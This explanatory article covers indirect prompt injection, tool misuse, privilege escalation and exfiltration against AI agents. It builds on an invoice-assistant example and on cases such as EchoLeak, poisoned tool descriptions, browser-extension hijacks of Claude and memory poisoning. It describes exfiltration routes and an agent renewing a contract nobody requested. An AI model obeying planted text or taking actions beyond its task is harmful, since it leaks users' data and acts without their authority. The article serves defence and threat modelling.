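# Indirect prompt injection and tool misuse: attacks on AI agents that content filters miss, and how to detect them

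## How an agent can be redirected by the text it reads

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that an AI agent will later read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them. An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools, which it can use to search a mailbox, open files, send messages or make payments until it has finished a task. If injected instructions lead it to use a tool for a purpose its user did not authorise, the result is tool misuse. The attacker needs no password, because an agent that reads its user's email will read email from anybody.

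Suppose a user asks an assistant that manages a company's mail and calendar to enter the payment dates of this week's invoices in the calendar. One of the five invoices contains a polite sentence asking the assistant to forward a file of bank details to an address outside the company. A text classifier, which scores text as safe or unsafe from its wording, may well let the sentence through because it reads like ordinary office mail.

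### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into six steps. For the invoice task, the steps are as follows.

1. The agent receives the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request about the invoices.
2. Some agents now fetch background material from a database. This assistant might pull up the company's payment rules.
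3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next. Some developers leave this step out.
4. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Here it is a search of the mailbox for this week's invoices.
5. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search.
6. The results, five invoices in full, join the context, which is the accumulated text the model works from. The loop goes back to step 2.

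On the next pass, the context holds the request, the earlier call and all five invoices, and the model writes another call. If all goes well, that call creates a calendar entry, four more follow, and the model then writes a short message saying the job is finished. If the injection works, one of the calls instead uses the mail tool to send the bank-details file to the outside address. That call has the same form as a legitimate one, since it names a real function, has valid arguments and comes from the agent.

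Telling the agent to ignore the invoices' contents would not help, because the payment dates are in them. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to act on what it finds along the way. The agent therefore has to use a stranger's text to decide which date to put in the calendar, without letting that text affect whether it sends a file outside the company.

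### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes commands and data through the same interface, while a conventional program can take them through separate ones. Software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) before the model processes it, and the system prompt, the user's request and the five invoices all arrive as one sequence of tokens.

Developers usually tag each stretch of text with a role, and each role has a degree of authority, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model may use a tool's output as information but should never follow it as instructions. The invoices came from a mailbox search, so they have the lowest authority. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.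 Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a text comes from largely by how it sounds, and that this impression tends to override the tag when the two conflict. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that separators, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary."

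How much of this could better training repair? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to settle the question with a proof. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and works on the vectors from then on. Suppose that a procedure inspects one of these vectors and has to decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, the two being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any such procedure can reach is

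error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the vectors from trusted text and those from untrusted text differ as populations. It is 0 if the two populations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible procedure still errs one time in twenty, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

At the model's input there is no such separation, because the word "forward" becomes the same vector in an invoice as in the user's request. In later layers, the surrounding text has altered each vector, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. The assumption looks reasonable given what Ye and colleagues measured.

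Pant and colleagues require only that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory stay the same when untrusted text changes in encoding but not in meaning. Even an assistant that forwarded the bank details at every polite request would pass, as long as it did so however the request was encoded. They prove that no mechanism working wholly inside the model can guarantee this, in part because training covers finitely many examples and a message can be encoded in infinitely many ways. The theorem gives no figure for how often a particular model will obey instructions in an invoice, and it does not apply where software outside the model decides which tool calls may run.

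### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection". In September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of a translation prompt going wrong, Willison (2022) observed in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers were building applications by appending a user's text to their own instructions, and that the text could therefore override those instructions. People often use the name for jailbreaking as well. Willison objects to this in a March 2024 post, collected in the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), because the two attacks have different targets and very different stakes.

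In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's safety training and obtain something the model was trained to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection targets an application built on the model, and Willison uses the term only for attacks that depend on trusted and untrusted text being joined together. The injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing. For example, someone using the invoice assistant might enter text that overrides the application developer's system prompt and makes the assistant reveal it.

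In the invoice case, the user is honest and the hostile text comes from a third party. Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) introduced this indirect form of prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can reach other people's systems remotely by putting instructions in an email or on a page that a search is likely to return. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications of their own. They also noted a borderline case, in which a user copies text from a website into a chat without noticing what it contains, so the text arrives as the user's own message.

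Text can also redirect a model when nobody intends it to. Willison reports that someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's software projects and asked it about the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a gerbil because its search step had found release notes that included an example prompt asking a model to play one.

The distinction from jailbreaking matters in practice because training a model to refuse forbidden content does little to protect the invoice assistant. Forwarding a file is not forbidden content, and the user might ask for exactly that tomorrow. In Willison's example of a proper request, a user tells an assistant to find a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to the user's partner. A theft would use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the source of the instruction.

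### The confused deputy

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get it executed. The dependable fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against relying on the analogy. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) argues that because a model only predicts the next token, it has no underlying distinction between data and instructions, and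 the problem may never be fully mitigated.

The NCSC advises security teams to regard prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy," according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and destroyed the billing records.

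Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had "no way to keep them apart." Checking for the billing file by name would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to use it. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one that the user supplied. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

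The invoice assistant is a deputy in this sense. It has to work in its user's accounts to be useful, so its tools run with the user's permissions, and the mail system receives a genuine instruction from the user's own account. The sender of the fifth invoice has no direct access to the bank-details file but can gain access through the assistant. Security engineers call this privilege escalation. They use the term exfiltration for moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

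The agent's case is worse than the compiler's in two ways. The person who misled Tymshare's compiler was the one running it, whereas the assistant's user only asked for some calendar entries. Hardy could also point to one piece of code that wrote statistics and another that wrote debugging output, and tie each to its proper authority. A language model reads the user's request and the invoice in the same computation, so its training or another part of the system has to keep the two authorities apart.

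### Measuring attacks and defences

Many of the published figures on such attacks come from AgentDojo, a test bed built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (*AgentDojo*, 2024). It pairs 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. That total has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Fixed functions inspect the simulated accounts to see whether, say, an email went out or money moved. This avoids relying on a second language model as judge, which the same injection might also fool.

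The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Suppose testers try ten wordings in each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one wording works in 20 of the scenarios. The attack success rate is then 2% of attempts but 20% of scenarios. The second figure is more relevant if the attacker can send ten emails. Debenedetti and colleagues count by scenario, meaning one user task paired with one attacker goal. When they run several attacks, they sometimes also count a scenario as lost if any of the attacks succeeds.

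Evaluating a detector, whether it inspects documents or tool calls, requires two further figures. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. In most mailboxes, harmless items vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. If 10,000 harmless documents and ten malicious ones arrive in a month, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10% catches nine attacks and misses one, and someone has to review 109 alerts to find the nine. The missed attack may still fail because the model can ignore the instruction, so a system's false-negative rate can differ from its attack success rate.

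Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence in place. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility both without attacks and under attack, and in the second case a task counts only if the agent completes it with no harmful side effects. The invoice assistant therefore fails if it enters all five dates correctly but also sends the file, even though its user would see nothing wrong in the calendar. Utility also helps in interpreting a low attack success rate, which can result from an agent's incompetence. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

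## Mapping what an attacker could make the agent do

AgentDojo includes a list of attackers' goals. Anyone protecting a real agent has to write a similar list, and can start by recording what the agent reads, which tools it can use, which credentials it holds (passwords, keys and access tokens for other systems), and how data could leave.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, has three useful terms for describing the results of an inventory. An agent's reachable surface is the systems and data it can access, everything it could do there, and every place it could send something. Its effective blast radius is the damage that security controls would still allow. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can cause before a person or a separate control has to make another decision. Because the invoice assistant can send mail,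 its maximum completed effect in the mailbox is a message that nobody can recall, rather than the bad draft it would be if the assistant could only draft mail.

### The invoice assistant's inventory

The table below assumes that the assistant carries out requests without asking the user first, keeps notes between sessions, and replies in a chat window that can display links and images. The assistant uses a single credential, the user's own sign-in, to access the mailbox, files and calendar.

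| Part of the system | Who can put text there | What the assistant can do | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Search, read, send, delete | A message to any address |
| Company files, including the bank details | Staff, and outsiders whose attachments staff save | Read, attach to mail | An attachment |
| Calendar | Staff, and anyone who can send an invitation | Create, change and delete entries | An invitation to an outside guest |
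| Payment-rules database | Staff who edit the rules | Read | No direct route |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | Read, write | No direct route |
| Mail and calendar connectors | The companies that supply them | Read the tool descriptions, call the tools | Data passed to the supplier's server |
| Chat window | The user | Show text, links and images | A request to the address in a link or image |

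The second column is easy to get wrong. Files stored inside the company can contain text written by outsiders, such as an attachment someone saved from a supplier's email. The assistant's notes can contain it too, since they may repeat anything the assistant has read. Read-only access also belongs in the table. It changes nothing in the system, but it can lead to a disclosure, which, as OpenAI points out, cannot always be undone.

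The table also has to be kept up to date. A connector, the software that links an agent to a service such as a calendar, may at first only read data, and a later update may let it change data too. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions that change data until the responsible person has reviewed them.

### How hostile text gets in

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the agent reads. This step uses only the agent's permission to read, and the harm depends on what the agent does next. Wang and colleagues classify developer and user prompts as trusted inputs, tool call results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as partially trusted. Most of the research they surveyed treats retrieval databases as trusted, which is too lenient if a database collects documents from outside.

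Email is the most exposed route because a stranger needs only an address to use it. A web page works only if the agent visits it, but the attacker does not need to own the page if it displays public comments. A document may pass through several honest people before an agent opens it, so the sender may not have written the instruction inside.

For coding agents, the equivalent is a code repository that outsiders can contribute to. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. It can be hard to tell whether such an action serves the user. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues observe in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that a malicious package may look relevant to the task, and that people often follow troubleshooting instructions from the internet without checking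 them. They conclude that such cases may need a person's judgement or a company rule.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route. Many agents obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The model learns what each tool does from the supplier's description, so the supplier, or anyone who tampers with the description, can put text in front of the model on every task. An attacker can also do this through a tool's output. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attacker causing a code-hosting tool to return suggestions for further actions. The agent treats these as workflow guidance and carries them out with its own credentials.

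Stored memory can delay an attack's effect. If the assistant saves a stranger's claim in its notes, it may act on that claim weeks later, in a session where nobody has sent it anything hostile.

### Using the agent's permissions

In tool misuse, an attacker uses input they control to exploit a permission that the agent legitimately holds. The potential harm depends on what the tool can do. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool accepts requests in ordinary language to clear out old records and summarise them. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the summary and the affected data outside the organisation, using only calls it has permission to make.

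An agent can also misuse a tool without any attacker. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Identifying misuse therefore requires knowing the agent's task as well as which calls it is permitted to make.

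In privilege escalation, the attacker again controls an input, but the agent or its user has a permission that the attacker lacks, as with the fifth invoice and the bank-details file. The harm is the access the attacker gains, which can extend beyond the systems in the inventory. For example, access to a mailbox can give access to other services, because their password-reset messages arrive there.

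Adding a second agent can expand what an attacker can do. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for managing a company's code repositories. When it hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, it passes the token along by mistake. An attacker who can send requests to the coordinating agent can then have it delete a private repository or make one public. An auditor who examines each agent separately may miss the problem, because the coordinating agent was never supposed to have the token. Sotiropoulos also describes an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents then send their messages to the fake one, which lets the attacker intercept or alter privileged instructions.

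### Ways out

Exfiltration requires private data that the agent can read and a channel that the attacker can observe. The attacker's text directs the agent to disclose the data through that channel, using the agent's own permission to read and send. Email is the most obvious channel. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds any tool that can make a web request, whether to call another service or load an image, and even a link that the user might click. A web address can contain the private data, and the server's owner sees the full address when the request arrives. Images are riskier than links because many programs load images automatically.

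Restricting the destination helps only if the restriction matches what the software does. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a Microsoft product that let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an outside server. Calendar invitations can also send data to outsiders. Xiang and colleagues give a sample policy that allows a new calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted, and the invoice assistant would need a similar rule even without its mail tool.

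### How ordinary steps add up to an attack

The four classes usually occur together in one attack. In the invoice case, the sentence in the fifth invoice is the injection. Opening the bank-details file for the sender is both tool misuse and privilege escalation, because the sender has no right to the file. Emailing the file out is exfiltration. A monitor that checked each step separately would register a mailbox search, a file being opened and an email with an attachment, all of which happen in the office every day.

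OpenAI advises companies to review an agent's capabilities in combination as well as individually. An agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages externally could leak that data, even if each capability was reasonable to approve on its own.

An attacker's text can cause harm without containing an instruction. Suppose an invoice gives a false contact address for a real supplier, and the assistant saves it in its notes. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send the supplier a confidential contract, and it sends the contract to the false address. This is not strictly prompt injection, because the attacker supplied a false fact and the user gave the instruction. But the contract is still leaked, and a classifier trained to find hidden commands would find none in the invoice.

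### The lethal trifecta

Willison's quick test for the risk of data theft checks for three capabilities, together called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data away. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read private data and send it out. Removing any one capability prevents the theft. The test depends only on what the agent can do, so it applies however an attack is worded.

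People can assemble the trifecta by accident. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can see the full set. A single tool may also provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories, and publish changes. A mail tool that can both read and send messages has the same three capabilities.

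In the collected posts, Willison argues that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, since the agent stays useful without it. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests and began reaching personal accounts in June 2026. OpenAI says in a help page quoted by Willison that an injection in a cached web page or an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

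The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. If the invoice assistant had no way to send anything, an injected sentence could still make it delete the user's mail or enter every payment date a month late. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 30 presented attacks on integrity, chiefly by hijacking an agent's goal or actions, while four presented attacks on confidentiality and two on availability. These are counts of research papers, not of real attacks, and a hijacked agent may go on to steal data. Still, a test for theft alone would miss much of what researchers have been trying to make agents do.

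### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and broadens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a record or a calendar entry. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation."

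Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. It can keep B and C if it reads mail only from trustworthy senders. It can keep A and C if it has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment. It can keep A and B if it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch during a session. It could start with A and C to browse the internet, then irreversibly disable its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

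The invoice assistant has all three properties, and none of these choices suits it perfectly. Accepting invoices only from a list of trusted senders would shut out new suppliers and still admit mail from a known supplier whose account had been hacked. The assistant cannot do its job without access to the company's mailbox. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would protect the bank details, but it would not satisfy the Rule of Two, because entering a date in the calendar also changes state. The user would have to approve calendar entries as well, or the developer would have to restrict them so that they didn't need approval.

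This is the rule's main advantage over the trifecta, because it covers attacks that alter or destroy data without sending any. The rule's weak point is the pairing of A and C. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things is capable of damage, yet it satisfies the rule as long as it lacks B. The rule works only if developers read "sensitive systems" broadly, to include anything whose loss would matter, such as the calendar. A developer who took B to mean secrets would leave the calendar out and conclude that an agent with write access to it needed no supervision.

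Another difficulty is that the rule covers only a single session. The assistant could read a stranger's invoice in one session and save a note, then start a new session the next day with access to the bank details and the mail tool. If the developer treats the notes as trusted, neither session has all three properties, but the attack passes from the first to the second. The same can happen between two agents that each satisfy the rule. For the rule to work, a note or message based on untrusted text must also count as untrusted.

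Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other precautions. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also leaves out what it calls lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. The consequences depend on who acts on that answer. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned memory entry influences a company's checks on a supplier payment. An assistant reports that the payment has passed, and a finance employee with full authority to pay approves the fraudulent payment.

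### The OWASP lists

The trifecta and the Rule of Two are short enough to apply in a meeting. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes broader checklists. Its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications reached a third version in August 2026. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the first list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the second applies once it becomes an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The invoice assistant belongs under the second list, but many real incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises reading both.

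The four attack classes correspond roughly to these OWASP categories:

| Attack class | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack; supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning |
| Tool misuse | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication |
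| Exfiltration | Sensitive information disclosure | No separate category; a result of several others |

The categories overlap because some name a cause and others a consequence. On a generous count, the theft of the bank details would fit at least three categories on each side of the table, so incident totals by category can mislead. The lists are more useful for finding risks that a shorter rule omits. The agentic list also includes unexpected code execution, cascading failures (in which one agent's error spreads through others), the exploitation of users' trust, and rogue agents that depart from their purpose. The LLM list includes unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up costs or ties up the service, a risk that neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two was designed to address.

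The order of the LLM list is a matter of judgement. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, and the experts kept prompt injection in first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried, or if investigators had filed the attacks under the disclosures they caused. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions and permissions and too much autonomy, all of which an inventory can reveal before an attack.

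### The assistant's worst outcomes

A ranked list does not show what matters most for a particular agent. An O'Reilly article suggests taking each action the agent can perform and asking what the worst result would be if the agent took it when it shouldn't. OpenAI's questions help sort these outcomes by whether they would be irreversible or costly, whether they would be hard to detect, and whether the agent could bring them about without another decision. For the invoice assistant, four outcomes stand out.

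1. Private data reaches an outsider. The assistant can read the bank-details file and the whole mailbox, and can send either to any address. Nobody can retrieve the data afterwards, and a forwarded password-reset message could cost the user another account as well.
2. The company pays a criminal. The assistant has no payment tool, but it can write to the accounts department from the user's address or tell the user that a supplier's bank details have changed. A colleague then makes the payment in good faith.
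3. Records disappear or become wrong. The assistant can delete mail and alter calendar entries without sending anything. A missing email may be recoverable from a backup if someone notices in time, whereas a slightly wrong payment date may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.
4. A false note stays in memory. The assistant might save an attacker's address as the proper contact for a supplier and use it in every later session. Deleting the original invoice would not remove the note.

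## What has happened in deployed products and on the open web

Researchers have shown that an attacker could cause some of the outcomes listed above in real products. Since late 2025, several companies have also searched the web for text aimed at agents. None of the cases or searches described below includes a confirmed loss caused by an agent obeying a planted instruction. They show which attacks are feasible and what some attackers are trying, but not how often the attacks succeed.

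### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The case closest to the invoice assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send a single email to extract private data through Copilot, which could read the company's data on its user's behalf. The attacker needed no account at the company, and the recipient did not have to click anything (a "zero-click" attack). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context.

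Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists it among several protections that the attack got past. One successful attack does not show how often the classifier fails.

Aim Labs reported the flaw, now registered as CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Until the fix, customers relied for about four months on protections that Aim Labs had already shown to be inadequate. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

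Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The product it targeted was in use, but the attack on record is the researchers' demonstration.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recognised EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which private data leaves through a link. Microsoft closed one such route, but Copilot still has to read both strangers' mail and private files to do its job.

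### Poisoned tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar theft through the description that a supplier writes for a Model Context Protocol tool. The tool appeared to do something trivial, but its description also contained instructions for the model. Following them, a coding assistant used its permission to read files on the user's computer and passed private access keys to the tool. The user could easily miss the instructions, because the model reads the whole description while the user may see little more than the tool's name.

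This was also a demonstration. No single vendor could fix the problem, because it could affect any program that passes suppliers' tool descriptions to a model unchecked. Invariant recommended that such programs show users the full description and detect any change to it after approval. Otherwise, a supplier could offer a harmless tool, wait for users to approve it and then rewrite the description.

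### Commands from another browser extension

In July, The Hacker News (2026) described a misuse of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension through which Anthropic's model Claude can act in the user's signed-in accounts. The commands came from another extension in the same browser, and the misuse required no hostile text.

The problem began with ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let another extension send its own instructions to Claude for Chrome. The security company LayerX demonstrated the flaw in April 2026 and called it a confused-deputy problem. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks with prompts built into Claude for Chrome. Another company, Manifold Security, then found that an extension with access to the Claude website could still start those tasks, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. Three of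 the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

A text classifier would not flag these prompts, because the attacker wrote none of them. Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection under the OWASP list, but tool misuse describes it better.

By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the task ran at once, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6. Manifold showed that a forged click could start a task, but did not show that stolen mail reached an attacker.

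The Hacker News unpacked the version of the extension released on 7 July and confirmed that the weakness was still there. This independent check is valuable because many findings about AI products are supported only by the company that announced them. Anthropic had acknowledged Manifold's report within a day in May, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. It had not released a patch by 14 July.

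By late August Anthropic had made the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, generally available on paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request before the action runs. It does not mention the forged click, and the classifier might not stop that attack, because if the forged click supplies the request, reading the user's mail matches it.

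Other companies' assistants had related weaknesses. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Forever Security used a single extension to reach the assistants in five products: Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The extension could direct the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings about the other three products come from Forever Security's own account.

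Forever Security reported a more serious result in November. Dispatch is a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program, which can run commands on a computer. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Forever Security's test, in which an extension sent tasks as though it were the user, and Claude installed and ran outside code. Claude did ask for approval, but an approval step protects users only if the attacker can't respond to it. Here the request appeared on a web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve it.

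The researchers say Anthropic accepted this report as valid in May, closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally, and told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. They said in early November that the flaw could still be exploited. Forever Security reported no real attacks using Dispatch or any of the five browser assistants. The attacks it described all require a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser, whereas EchoLeak required only an email address.

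### Poisoned memory

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a threat model for memory poisoning, which could keep a false supplier address in the invoice assistant's notes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* recounts Forcepoint's scenario, in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption containing hidden text that names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves the claim as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that firm.

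In this hypothetical scenario, the attacker exploits the assistant's permission to write to its own memory. No private data leaves the system at that stage, but the user may later give money or personal details to the wrong company. TechRadar says researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, though it identifies no victims.

TechRadar also cites results for MINJA, a memory attack that researchers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In tests on three models, the attack stored false records more than 95% of the time and reached the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. These figures don't measure the danger in Forcepoint's scenario, because the MINJA attacker asks the agent questions through its normal interface, while Forcepoint's attacker can only write a web page and wait for an agent to visit. A January 2026 paper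 on agents that handle health records, which TechRadar also cites, notes that the MINJA tests took place under idealised conditions.

TechRadar reports no vendor changes in response to Forcepoint's work. Forcepoint proposes that assistants store each memory with its source and a risk score, and ask the user to resolve contradictions. Until vendors adopt similar measures, users can at least review their saved memories occasionally in the memory settings.

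### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers' demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals are doing. In 2026, three companies published evidence from the web itself. Google searched an archive of public pages, and Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examined telemetry collected by the company's own systems. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in detail and tests models against them.

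| Company | Method | What it found | Totals missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Searched monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages for known phrases; Gemini classified the matches and people reviewed the results | Mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to guide or deter AI systems; a 32% rise in malicious cases from November 2025 to February 2026 | Pages with malicious text |
| Palo Alto Networks | Sorted detections in its telemetry by apparent aim and technique | 12 published cases and 22 techniques, with percentages for the most common aims | Detections behind the percentages |
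| Zscaler | Analysed two campaigns, then ran an agent against the sites using 26 models | 10 code repositories linked to similar sites; 4 models made the fraudulent payment in a sandbox | Agents that visited the sites |

None of the three counted the deployed agents that obeyed or the money and data that their owners lost.

Google's early searches mostly found articles and research papers about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases as the attacks. After filtering these out, Google found few attempts to steal data and little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Several sites had instructions to delete files, but Google judged these attacks unlikely to work.

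The scan has two large gaps. The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and it contains no private email. Google also began by searching for well-known phrases, so a polite request like the one in the fifth invoice would probably never have reached Gemini or the human reviewers. The 32% rise is hard to interpret without knowing whether the starting figure was closer to 50 pages or 50,000.

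Palo Alto Networks was more alarmed, describing indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized." But the most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Data destruction accounted for 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation for 9.5%. The company rates severity by the intended effect of the text because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A line telling an agent to delete a database counts as critical, even if no agent that reads the page can delete one. Google attributed most of the destructive text it found to pranks and experiments by individual website owners.

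The strongest evidence of criminal intent in the Palo Alto Networks data is a page selling a fraudulent product, which the company first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, and the seller stood to profit if one worked. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. Scanning pages only for hidden text would miss 37.8% of the injections in its data, because they were in plain view.

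### Sites aimed at agents that can pay

In the first campaign Zscaler described, a site posing as documentation for a programming library contained instructions for visiting agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, was designed to make AI systems recommend it as the real one.

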